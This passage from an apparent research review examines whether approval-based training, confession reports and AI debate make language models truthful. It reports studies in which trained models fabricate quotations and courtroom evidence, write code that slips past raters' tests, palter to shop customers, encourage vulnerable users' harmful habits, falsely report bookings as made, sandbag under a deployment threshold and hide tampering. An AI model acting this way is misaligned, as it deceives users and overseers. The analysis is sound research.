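In another of Roger's models, the answerer supports its case with quotations from a large body of text, but the judge understands only Spanish. A Spanish quotation for the true side makes the judge certain, and any other quotation leaves the judge at 50%. The answerer doesn't know about the language problem, so to it the judge seems to recognise the truth at random.

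Suppose 2% of questions have a relevant text in Spanish. Arguing for the truth then has an expected score of 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51. If a false case can never produce a decisive quotation, its expected score is at most 0.50. Arguing for the truth is therefore always the better strategy, even though the judge can't tell the sides apart on 98% of questions and would reach the right answer in a debate only 51% of the time.

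This result holds only while the answerer hasn't learned which questions the judge can check. Once it learns that the judge reads only Spanish, it has nothing to gain from the truth on the other 98% of questions, and any small advantage of the false answer, such as a shorter text or a more welcome conclusion, would determine which answer it gives. Training tends to teach it this, because it sees thousands of verdicts and the decisive ones all involve Spanish texts, a pattern simple enough for a model to learn quickly. Roger's argument is stronger for blind spots that are harder to describe, such as a rater's patchy knowledge of housing law.

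#### Working out the answer first

Choosing a side can also help a model find the truth. Suppose only a long calculation can settle whether a mathematical statement is true. A debater who must defend an assigned side has little reason to do the calculation in front of the judge, because half the time it would support the opponent. An open consultant can do the calculation first and then argue for whichever side it supports, using the calculation as the best evidence.

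#### A judge who learns to trust

In open consultancy, a judge who is also learning may discover that the consultant is usually right and start to approve everything it proposes. The reward then no longer distinguishes good answers from bad ones. Roger's solution is for the judge to score each justification as if the side had been assigned at random rather than chosen by the consultant.

Paid raters could follow such a rule, but ordinary users would find it difficult. A model's good record can weaken the checks that helped produce it, because somebody who has had fifty good answers from a chatbot is unlikely to check the fifty-first, and reasonably so. In the example above, if her checking rate falls from 10% to 5%, the false answer with four false claims rises from 0.59 to 0.73 and again does better than the truthful one.

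### Whether the truth is more convincing without an opponent

Akbir Khan, who led the QuALITY debate study, objected that there is no reason to expect c_T to exceed c_F when the judge is not an expert and hears only one side. He said he could write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one might accept it. In a debate, the judge compares the two and can choose only one. The same argument can therefore be more convincing under one procedure than under another, so a comparison of open consultancy with debate can't assume fixed values of c_T and c_F. Khan added that when the false case is more convincing, open consultancy is worse than assigning sides at random, because a hostile model will mislead the judge whenever it can.

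The square root example is also difficult for spot checks, because a bad proof needs only one false step. A judge who checks each step with probability 10% will miss that step 90% of the time, so the proof earns 0.81 in the example above, however long it is. An opponent who found the false step could tell her to check it.

Roger agreed that debate would probably work better with very capable systems, largely because debaters need to answer each other's arguments. He thought it was unclear on which tasks this starts to matter, and said only experiments could settle it. *Open consultancy* supports his own view with a result from Khan and colleagues' study. Consultants were considerably more convincing to the study's AI judge when they argued for the correct answer, even after the researchers selected the most persuasive of several attempts. The gap in approval narrowed as the selection became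 stronger, but Roger expected it to widen if measured in log-odds.

The true side's advantage could shrink by one measure and grow by another. If approval for the true side rises from 90% to 98% while approval for the false side rises from 70% to 90%, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 8, but the difference in log-odds grows from 1.35 to 1.69. Which measure matters depends on how the developer turns approval into reward. Roger thinks log-odds are the natural choice for a judge that states a probability. A thumbs-up gives the model the same reward whether the user was barely persuaded or certain, so the true side's advantage would shrink for a model trained on thumbs-up ratings.

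Khan is right that Roger assumes the condition and does not derive it. But when the answerer is uncertain, the condition only requires the truth to be more convincing on average over the questions that the answerer can't tell apart, not on every question.

### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to apply this idea. After the model answers, it is told to write a report on its answer, which OpenAI calls a confession. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can admit it without losing the reward it gained by cheating.

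The judge of the confession does not know for certain whether the model cheated. If the developer knew, it could punish the cheating directly. Instead, the developer rewards the model for an account that the judge finds complete, accurate and well supported, so the confession score is another form of approval. OpenAI expects the model to confess honestly because a true account with evidence is generally easier to produce than an invented one that convinces the judge.

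Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, call honesty the "path of least resistance" and explain why a model might cheat in its answer and then tell the truth about it. Suppose a coding problem is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. The trick then has the higher expected reward. When the model has to report what it did, even if a false denial would also fool the judge 50% of the time, an honest confession has a higher expected reward as long as the judge accepts it more than 50% of the time. That should be easy to achieve, because the model can point to the line of code that contains the trick.

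c_F is 0.50 for both questions, but c_T is 0.10 for the code and perhaps 0.90 for the confession. Confession training asks a question on which the truth is more convincing, but it leaves the incentives for the original answer unchanged. With these numbers, cheating and then admitting it earns 0.50 + 0.90 = 1.40, while an honest attempt followed by an honest report earns 0.10 + 0.90 = 1.00. OpenAI accepts that confessions expose bad behaviour but do not prevent it.

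#### A judge that could not count

The most relevant experiment used a deliberately weak judge. OpenAI gave the model writing tasks with rules about sentence length, such as a letter that alternates sentences of 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting words, and during training the model learned to write the required number in brackets after a sentence, whatever its true length. The judge often accepted the false count. As the model used this trick more often, the judge became worse at spotting answers that broke the rule.

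The same weak model judged the confessions, yet they became more accurate during training. By the end, the model being trained admitted nearly every time that it had missed the word counts. Barak and colleagues think this is because the judge, though poor at finding the mistake, could easily confirm it once the model confessed to it.

This is good evidence for the central claim of the partial-checking reply, because the same judge was fooled on one question but not the other, and the questions differed in how easy the truth was to verify. However, OpenAI did not run the same training without the confession reward. Gabriel Wu defended the experiment against the suggestion that confession training mostly makes reports more thorough, and he expected confessions to have been much less accurate without the training. An Anthropic researcher who had worked on similar methods expected the opposite.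 In that researcher's unpublished coding experiments, models that learned to cheat did not become more likely to hide it when asked. If that also holds for word counts, the model would have confessed without the reward, and we would learn little from the experiment about what the reward achieved.

#### How often the model fails to confess

OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and gave it tests designed to provoke cheating, invented facts and other bad behaviour. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases.

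That figure is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in half of all cases, it concealed about 9% of its misbehaviour, and if it misbehaved in a fifth, it concealed 22%. OpenAI says almost all the failures came from confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

The low figure is weaker evidence of honesty than it looks. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before the extra training, and when the OpenAI team examined the untrained model's errors, they found no deliberate omissions there either. The team acknowledges that it chose the tests to produce bad answers rather than dishonest confessions. A stronger test would be to train a model that lies about what it has done and see whether it stops.

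The Anthropic researcher's group had tried something closer to this. They trained models to admit deception and then tested them in five unfamiliar settings, three of which used models trained to lie. The average rate of honest answers rose from 27% to 52%. The group also tried to make the model treat a separate part of its output as reserved for the truth, but this did no better than general honesty training, and the model told the same lies there. OpenAI's method depends on this kind of separation, though its training differed and its researchers remain cautiously optimistic.

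#### The result on sandbagging

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. After the training, a model that had misbehaved was more likely to name an instruction it had broken and explain how. This held for most tests, but the result appeared to get worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. In this test, the model has learned that its developers will not deploy it if it scores above 50%, which gives it a reason to answer some questions wrongly.

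Most of the apparent failures were borderline. The model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the threshold. Whether this counts as a confession depends on whether the evaluator wants to know what the model did or why.

The pattern fits the theory behind confessions uncomfortably well. A judge can easily verify that an answer is wrong but not the motive behind it, so a report that includes a motive may score no higher than one that omits it. In discussion, the authors agreed that confessions are currently better at revealing what a model did than why it did it, and that the result deserves more study. This could matter a great deal in practice, since accidental and deliberate wrong answers call for very different responses.

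### When concealment pays

A commenter on Barak and colleagues' post described a case in which the incentive to confess disappears. Suppose a model has subtly tampered with a measurement. It could list a few small faults and keep quiet about the tampering, which the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing. Or it could explain the tampering, with a 5% chance that the judge fails to understand and marks the report as inaccurate. If the reward is 1 for a successful report and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is 0.999 for concealment and 0.95 for honesty.

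Confession is therefore attractive for crude tricks and much less so for sophisticated ones. A judge can easily confirm that a sentence has eleven words, not twelve, but subtle tampering is hard to notice and hard to explain, and both are reasons to stay silent about it.

The commenter suggested a large bonus for the most serious fault that the model accurately confesses. In the example, just over 5% of the normal reward would be enough, but if the judge had only a 20% chance of understanding the explanation, the bonus would have to be about four times the normal reward. A bonus that large would also encourage a model to invent misdeeds. If the judge believed an invented misdeed a quarter of the time, inventing it would earn an average of 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 times the normal reward, more than an honest report that nothing serious had happened.

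The authors replied that they were looking at ways to make the judge more powerful, for example by letting it use more computing time than the model it judges. They planned a heavy penalty for leaving tampering or a judgement call out of the confession. They also pointed out that a model can mention an issue without knowing how to resolve it. For example, it can easily say that a request was borderline, even though it may be hard to say whether the request deserved a refusal.

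If tampering had only a 0.1% chance of discovery, a penalty alone would have to be 49 times the normal reward to make confession the better choice. If a stronger judge noticed the tampering 2% of the time, a penalty of 1.5 times the reward would be enough. Improving the judge therefore helps far more than raising the penalty, and a better judge may also understand more of the honest explanations.

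Another proposal from the discussion was to plant opportunities to cheat in the training tasks. The developer knows about these in advance, so it can reward the model for reporting even subtle ones. If the model couldn't tell planted cases from others, only about 5% of its tampering would need to involve planted ones to reduce its chance of getting away with concealment to about 95%, no better than honesty. But the method fails if the model can recognise the planted cases, because it can learn to confess only to those.

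A report that nothing went wrong is harder to check than any of these confessions, which all point to something the judge can examine. To verify it, the judge would have to search the whole answer, which is the task that confessions were supposed to make easier. A model that has learned to predict what a person would conclude will report no problems whenever a person would think there were none. Barak and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that a model may honestly answer the questions people ask it but not the ones they didn't think to ask.

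### What happens as answerers learn to predict the judge

Defenders of confession training accept that a model may well learn to make false statements if it can predict perfectly which ones will go undetected. They hope that real models will predict this imperfectly, so that telling the truth will be safer. How imperfect the predictions need to be depends on how large an advantage the truth has on average.

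Roger's model of the noisy judge can be extended to show this. Suppose the answerer can predict part of the noise before it chooses a side. If r is the share of the variance that it can predict, the same for both sides, it chooses the truth with probability

Φ(√2 × ε / (σ × √r))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives the results for a small average advantage, a fifth of a standard deviation, and for a large one, a full standard deviation.

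| Share of the noise the answerer can predict | Truth chosen, small advantage | Truth chosen, large advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 92% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 67% | 99% |
| 25% | 61% | 92% |
| All | 56% | 76% |

When the truth has only a slight advantage, most of the benefit of uncertainty disappears once the answerer can predict a tenth of the noise. When the advantage is large, the answerer still chooses the truth 92% of the time even if it can predict a quarter of the noise. If it can predict all of the noise, the benefit is gone, and it chooses the truth only as often as the truth is the more convincing answer.

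Developers who rely on the judge's unpredictability therefore get less protection as models improve, unless the truth's average advantage also grows. It might, because a more capable model can also explain the truth better and find stronger evidence for it. We can't tell from the argument which effect would be larger.

Developers can make a judge less predictable by choosing at random which claims to check, varying the judges, and bringing in an expert for a small share of answers. If the judge checks a random 10% of claims, a model can't predict which claims will be checked next, however many past verdicts it has studied. This sets a minimum chance of detection that doesn't depend on the model's ability.

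The floor covers only claims the judge can check. Random selection will not help if nobody can verify a claim about a model's motive, or about a chain of reasoning too long for any available judge to follow. A capable model could learn which claims cannot be checked and put its falsehoods there.

One of the confession authors suggested that habit might also offer protection. Training might make honest confession a reflex that the model can't suppress, much as one could train a model always to put an exclamation mark after the word "apple". A model hiding something might then try to get around this reflex by writing material into its context that would make the confession inaccurate. The author said that nobody yet knows how to stop this, but that it would be significant progress if models had to go to such lengths to cheat.

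## What models trained on approval have learned to do

The arguments so far don't establish what a real network learns when approval is the reward. Several research groups have trained models on approval, or directly on persuasion, and compared the answers with the truth, though the most direct of these experiments has drawn the most dispute.

### Higher approval without higher accuracy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on two tasks and asked people to judge the results. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a QuALITY story and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote Python programs for problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem.

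The researchers used two reward models for the stories. One was trained on human verdicts from Khan and colleagues' debate study, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and pick the better one. A pilot study had shown that people usually check programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This crude reward correlated with human verdicts almost as well as people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 and 0.63).

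Thirty-five experienced readers then judged answers about stories that the models gave before and after training. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the story. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
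|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, debate-study verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

The models' accuracy barely changed, so we can work out where the extra approval came from. Each extra approval adds a rating error if the answer is wrong and removes one if it is right. If accuracy stayed exactly the same, approvals of wrong answers rose by about 11, 8 and 14 points in the three settings. Approvals of right answers fell by about 5 points in the first and hardly changed in the other two. In the first setting, raters who had the story in front of them ended up judging answers less accurately than chance.

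The raters' comments help explain this. Before training, the story model often contradicted itself or supported a wrong answer with irrelevant evidence. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, and the statistics and quotations it invented fitted its answer. Before training, the programming model's incorrect programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote. The model learned to get past these predictable checks, and after training its incorrect programs could pass all three to five of a rater's tests and were harder to read. Raters spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and still made more mistakes.

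For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness. These models became more accurate, and they misled raters far less often when they were wrong.

### The missing stories

The story model was right about half the time both before and after training, no better than guessing between two options. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a likely reason in the code, which cut off each story after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether the remaining fragment contained enough information to settle the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not for 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, without any of the story.

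A model in this position can hardly learn to answer correctly, because it usually lacks the evidence and the reward model could not identify a correct answer anyway. Training can improve only the model's argument. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question, and its reward still rose.

They then gave the full story to both the answerer and the reward model. The story was too long for Llama 2, the original model, so they switched to the newer Llama 3.1. They also had the answerer reason before it answered, and they marked for the reward model which quotations matched the story. Accuracy now rose from 49% to about 72%.

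To find out how much the stories mattered, they removed them again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The full stories therefore account for most of the gain in accuracy. The earlier decline disappeared even without them, because of either the newer model or the new prompts, which the team did not test separately. They also counted the result as reward hacking only if accuracy fell, but Wen and colleagues claimed that approval can rise without accuracy rising. A model that becomes more convincing while still guessing would fit that claim.

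The re-examination covers one of the three settings and includes no new human raters. Each run needed eight high-end processors for about three days, so a university team could not easily repeat it. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that the experiment shows how often models mislead people in ordinary training with paid raters.

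Wen and colleagues replied that they had hidden the story from the reward model on purpose, because people with limited time can't check a long document for every answer. They said earlier debate studies had also hidden the story from the judge. They added that training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. Their critics point out that the paper doesn't mention hiding the story or cutting off texts, and that the judges in Khan and colleagues' study could at least rely on the marked quotations.

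The defence is stronger for the rater than for the chatbot. A rater may well approve an answer about the tenant's lease without opening the lease, but the chatbot that wrote the answer has usually been able to read it. The table shows what each could see during training on the stories.

| | Reward model sees the story | Reward model does not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Answerer sees the whole story | Accuracy rises from 49% to about 72% | Not tested |
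| Answerer sees a fragment | Not tested | Accuracy stays near 50% |

Together, the two results show that approval training can teach a model to read carefully when both it and the judge have the evidence, and to argue well for a guess when neither does. Most of the dispute about truth and approval concerns the top right cell, where the answerer knows something the judge can't see.

The programming task comes closer to that case. The model saw the whole problem about two-thirds of the time, while the reward depended on only two tests. Chandna and colleagues found flaws here too, including a limit on program length that may have encouraged dense code. But they did not rerun this task, and they said they would be somewhat surprised if the flaws explained most of the effect. For now, the programs provide better evidence than the stories do that approval training can teach a model to mislead.

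### When only the answerer knows

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared small open models before and after training for immediate customer satisfaction. Each model acted as an AI assistant in a simulated shop. The assistant had a table of each product's features, while the customer saw only the price and asked for a product with a particular feature. For the cheapest of three products, the table showed that it had the feature, showed that it did not, or left the entry blank. The researchers built 1,200 scenarios of each kind.

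These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| What the assistant's table shows | Claims the feature, before training | Claims the feature, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Entry is blank | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three cases are equally common, so we can calculate how often the assistant was right when it told a customer yes. Before training, it was right about 73% of the time. After training, it was right 39% of the time, hardly better than the 33% it would achieve by saying yes to everybody. Customers still preferred the trained assistant, giving over 80% of its responses the top rating, a large increase over the untrained version.

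The training also changed how the assistant misled people. The largest increase was in paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Holding the other tactics constant, Liang and colleagues estimated that the harm paltering did to customers' choices nearly doubled after training, making it the most harmful of the four tactics they studied. This weakens the partial-checking reply, because a customer who checked each statement would find nothing false.

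The shop is a hard test of honesty because the customer can't check anything and rates the assistant before finding out what the product is like. She would also most like to hear good news about the cheapest product. On a broader set of questions for 100 kinds of AI assistant, the same training increased the use of each of the four tactics by only about 8–10%. Another model did most of the labelling. It usually matched the majority view, but people often disagreed about whether a response was misleading. The figures for plain claims about features are more reliable, because the researchers could check those claims against the table.

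### Finding the users who can be misled

A model may face many judges without information about which of them it can fool. That uncertainty was one reason to expect truthful answers to be the easiest way to win approval. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this reasoning. Micah Carroll, one of the paper's two lead researchers, later helped re-examine Wen and colleagues' experiment.

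The team trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user describes a temptation, such as drug use, and approves if the chatbot encourages it. The model had already been through safety training and gave sensible advice at first, but within a few rounds it was encouraging the users. Training relied on random sampling to find answers that earned approval, so small variations in the model's initial answers were enough to start this change.

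The researchers then made only 2% of users respond this way and had the rest prefer good advice. The model learned to encourage the 2% and kept giving the others good advice. It told the two groups apart using background text about each user, which suggested either that the person was gullible and dependent on the chatbot or that they made their own decisions.

A model can gain approval by treating even a small group of users differently. Suppose 2% of users are dependent, and they approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of good advice 30% of the time, while the others approve of encouragement 10% of the time and of good advice 80% of the time. A model that encourages everybody gets about 12% approval, and one that gives everybody good advice gets 79%. If it can tell the groups apart, it can encourage the dependent users, advise the rest well, and get 80.2%. The other 98% of users don't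 prevent this, because their ratings don't depend on how the model treats the 2%. A developer who watched only the average would see a gain of about one point.

In another setting, the chatbot tries to book a ticket with a tool that returns an error. The user can't see the error and tends to react badly when told about it. The trained model often claimed that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether she really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This fits the earlier argument about judges who see only part of what happened.

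Williams and colleagues had limited success in preventing these behaviours. Adding safety examples to training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

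The study used simulated users, so it does not show how many real people reward bad advice. The background text also made the vulnerable users easy to recognise. Real conversations may contain fewer clues about who is vulnerable, although a chatbot that remembers past conversations would have more clues to use.

### Inventing evidence for a juror who cannot check

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, rewarded persuasion directly. They took 1,221 courtroom games from a dataset of trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. One model acts as the prosecutor, with a numbered list of the evidence, and has three rounds to persuade an AI juror to convict. After each round, the juror gives a probability that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor's reward is the total increase in that probability, plus a small bonus for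 correct formatting. The prosecutor is instructed to be honest, but its reward does not depend on honesty.

Researchers trained small Qwen models as prosecutors, with a larger Qwen model as the juror. A neutral juror started with a 50% estimate of guilt, while a stubborn one started at 10% and was told to demand overwhelming evidence. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor raised the stubborn juror's estimate by an average of 49 points. After training, it raised the estimate by 86 points, to about 96%. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. In one theft case, the trained prosecutor invented a handwritten confession and a surveillance video from a pub.

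The juror had no way to catch the false claims, because it could not see the list of evidence and had been told that the prosecutor might withhold evidence but that anything it revealed was true. In the formula from the previous section, the chance of a check is zero, so six false claims are no riskier than one. The experiment shows what a model learns when a judge trusts everything it hears, but not how much checking would have stopped the fabrication.

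Making the juror more sceptical did not by itself reduce fabrication. The prosecutor fabricated evidence in 73% of games after training against the neutral juror, and in nearly all games after training against the stubborn one. When a juror demands stronger proof but can't verify it, the prosecutor gains more from inventing evidence, because the real evidence often isn't strong enough. A rater who marks down vague answers without checking the precise ones could reward fabrication in the same way.

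#### Honest arguments also worked

Wei and colleagues also collected 8,800 games and labelled each for 42 persuasion strategies to see which were associated with conviction, adjusting for the strength of the case, the prompt and the prosecutor model. False information, distortion of real evidence and attempts to dictate the juror's belief were among the strategies most strongly associated with conviction, but honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with it. These are correlations, so they do not show how well a prosecutor would do with honest methods alone.

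The researchers conclude that training could favour whichever effective strategy was easiest to discover. This is the first sense of "cheap", ease of finding, and it suggests that dishonesty can spread even where honest arguments persuade. A prosecutor who invents evidence can supply whatever the argument needs, instead of having to reason from the evidence that exists.

The prosecutor always argues for conviction, even if the defendant is innocent. The setting is therefore a form of consultancy, and it measures the honesty of the argument, not of the conclusion. An answerer that could choose its side could instead argue for acquittal when the evidence was weak.

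#### Adding a judge who can see the record

In a further experiment, a second model did have the evidence list. It checked each game for 11 forbidden strategies and took 0.3 off the reward for each one the prosecutor used. When training started from instructions that explained which strategies were forbidden, it reduced the average number of forbidden strategies by a little over half. Training the prosecutor first on clean examples from a stronger model increased the reduction to 72% for the smaller model and 61% for the larger. Persuasiveness still improved, but by much less than it did without penalties.

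These results support the view that honesty is more rewarding when judges are better informed. However, the penalties reduced threats and pressure more than they reduced falsehoods. The design of the penalty may be part of the reason. It was the same for one fabricated claim as for six, so a prosecutor that had already invented one piece of evidence could invent more without further penalty. Inventing evidence was also worthwhile if it raised the juror's estimate by more than 30 points. A separate penalty for each fabricated claim would have been closer to the checking that the partial-checking reply describes.

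Giving the model a list of forbidden strategies without penalizing their use had little lasting effect. The model used them less at first, but training on persuasion alone soon brought them back. In some cases the model wrote in its reasoning that a strategy was forbidden, then used it in its argument anyway.

### Persuading people with many claims

An AI juror that follows instructions to trust the evidence may be easier to fool than a person. The largest experiments with people concern political opinion. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 adults in the UK. Most talked with one of 19 models that tried to change their view on one of 707 issues. The researchers measured agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after, and compared the change with a control group's.

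One of their methods resembles approval training. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would move a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest score. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, went from about 6 points to about 9, matching or exceeding a much larger commercial model of the time.

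Choosing replies with a reward model added only about 0.6 points for models that companies had already trained extensively, and it had no measurable effect in one of the two studies that tested it on them. The researchers suggest that these models' replies vary less, which gives the reward model less to choose from. Training the models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations had no significant effect.

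Prompting models to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, more than any other style of argument tested, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's values. A plain instruction to be persuasive moved them by 8.3 points. With the facts prompt, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, or roughly one every 20 seconds in a conversation of average length (about nine minutes). It made fewer than 10 otherwise.

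Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The falsehoods themselves may not have persuaded people. A model that has to produce more facts may run out of ones it knows well, and people may respond to the amount of evidence whether or not it is true. Even then, approval training would reduce accuracy as a side effect of selecting for persuasion.

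The finding also complicates the earlier calculation, which assumed that the judge checks a fixed share of claims, so that each extra claim gave her another chance to catch a falsehood. A person with limited time is more likely to check a fixed number. If she checks one claim at random and one is false, she has a 20% chance of catching it in an answer with five claims, but only 4% in an answer with 25. Adding true claims therefore makes a false one less likely to be caught, but adding claims makes no difference if one in five of them is also false.

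*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI systems are more persuasive than human experts in written conversation. But a skilled persuader can raise both c_T and c_F, so we can't infer from this advantage which of the two rises more.

Participants in the UK experiments also did not rate the models. They reported political opinions, which often have no correct answer, and someone a model persuades may not give it a thumbs-up. The results are better evidence of what persuades people than of what today's chatbots learn from people's ratings.

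### Whether the model still knows the truth

Approval training could produce either a liar or a model that is sincerely mistaken, and the experiments contain evidence of both.

In the simulated shop, Liang and colleagues estimated the assistant's beliefs by asking it multiple-choice questions and recording the probability it gave to each answer. They then measured how closely its claims followed those beliefs. The link between the two became much weaker after training, which the researchers attribute mainly to a change in what the assistant told customers, rather than in what it believed about the products.

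The courtroom experiment partly supports the opposite conclusion. Wei and colleagues asked versions of the model from different stages of training whether claims the prosecutor had fabricated were true. Later versions accepted more of these claims, even though the fabrications had become easier to spot. The models made more mistakes when asked during a trial than when asked separately. Training on persuasion seems to have made the model worse at telling evidence from fabrication, especially in the role in which it fabricated claims.

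Exercises in recognising fabricated evidence restored that ability but not the model's honesty. The model became almost perfect at the exercises, yet it used about as many forbidden strategies as before. The penalties reduced its use of forbidden strategies without making it much better at recognising fabrications.

When Williams and colleagues gave their trained models a private space to reason, they found some signs of deliberate manipulation. More often, the reasoning justified whatever the training had rewarded, for example by presenting encouragement of a harmful habit as good for the user.

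The distinction affects which safeguards might work. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect deception. One probing method almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it. Wen and colleagues found that an improved version did little better than guessing on their own model, which had not been deliberately trained to deceive. By contrast, *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) reports that probes worked reliably on models that knowingly gave false answers. One explanation is that Wen and colleagues' model often did not represent its programs as wrong, so the probe had no hidden knowledge to find.

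### Comparing models before and after preference training

Most of the comparisons above use training that researchers designed for the purpose. One comparison in *Strategic Dishonesty* instead used a publicly available model, before and after its developers trained it on human preferences, and found no effect.

The paper studies what models do when a user asks for help with something harmful. A model can refuse, comply, or pretend to comply by giving instructions that look dangerous but do not work. Some of the more than 80 models tested often pretended, while others almost never did. The researchers tested whether preference training was responsible, using two families of open models, Tülu 3 and MiroThinker, whose developers had trained them first on example answers and then on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The versions from before preference training pretended slightly more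 often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

This is evidence against the idea that preference training makes models dishonest in every respect, but it covers very little of the present dispute. Two model families are a small sample, and a difference that is not significant may still be real. The model was also given descriptions and examples of the three options, so the test measured which one it would choose, not whether it would start deceiving people unprompted. Most importantly, a false answer to a harmful request protects other people from the user. The comparison doesn't show whether the same training would make a model more likely to tell a tenant that she can leave in June.

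## Whether the truthful side wins debates

In most of those experiments, the judge heard from only one model. Nobody told the customer in the simulated shop that the product lacked the feature, and the courtroom juror never heard from the defence. Supporters of debate think this is why false answers did so well. They expect a second model, rewarded for exposing the first one's mistakes, to restore the advantage of truthful answers.

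### Why an opponent might help

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through a zero-sum game. Two models each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which model gave the most true, useful information.

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary between settings. They hope that, if the claim holds, the best strategy for both models is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, because the opponent would expose a lie.

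If one model wrongly tells the tenant that thirty days' notice is enough, she might have to read forty pages to find the mistake on her own. If the other model quotes clause 14, she only has to read that clause. In the earlier example, a judge who checked each claim with probability 10% approved of an answer with one false claim 81% of the time. If an opponent finds the false claim in 80% of cases and the judge confirms the objection in 90% of those, the false claim goes uncaught only 28% of the time, and the answer's approval rate falls to 0.90 × 0.28, or about 25%. An opponent can also quote the schedule of fees that a misleading answer left out, which the judge would not find by checking the answer's claims.

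The calculation leaves out unsound objections. A model defending the false answer can attack the true answer by misreading a clause, so an opponent helps the true answer only if sound objections succeed more often than unsound ones.

The truthful side always wins debates about some mathematical questions. Suppose two models debate how many primes there are below a billion, and one gives a wrong total. It must then give separate totals for the lower and upper halves of the range. If these don't add up to the original total, the judge sees the mistake. If they do, at least one of them is wrong, and the opponent says which. Each round halves the disputed range, so after about 30 rounds the models disagree only about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check.

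Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume a judge that can do only a modest amount of computing (polynomial in the size of the question). If a single model presents its case, the judge can settle only questions whose answers come with a proof short enough to check. With two perfect debaters, it can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. They offer this as an analogy, not as a prediction about people and language models.

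Perfect play is a strong assumption, because the honest model may have to count an enormous number of primes itself to say which half of the range contains the mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the original framework allowed the honest side to simulate an exponential number of steps. They designed debates that the honest side can win with a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent with exponentially more computation. Outside mathematics, the honest side may fail to find the flaw in a long and tangled argument, and a judge who takes its silence as agreement will then reach the wrong verdict.

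The original paper tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. Two debaters saw the whole picture, claimed that it showed different digits, and took turns revealing pixels, which they could select but not falsify. The classifier identified the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 88.9% of the time after a debate. When the liar did not have to commit to a digit in advance, and so could change its claim during the debate, the figure dropped to 74.4%.

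### Persuasive debaters and persuasive consultants

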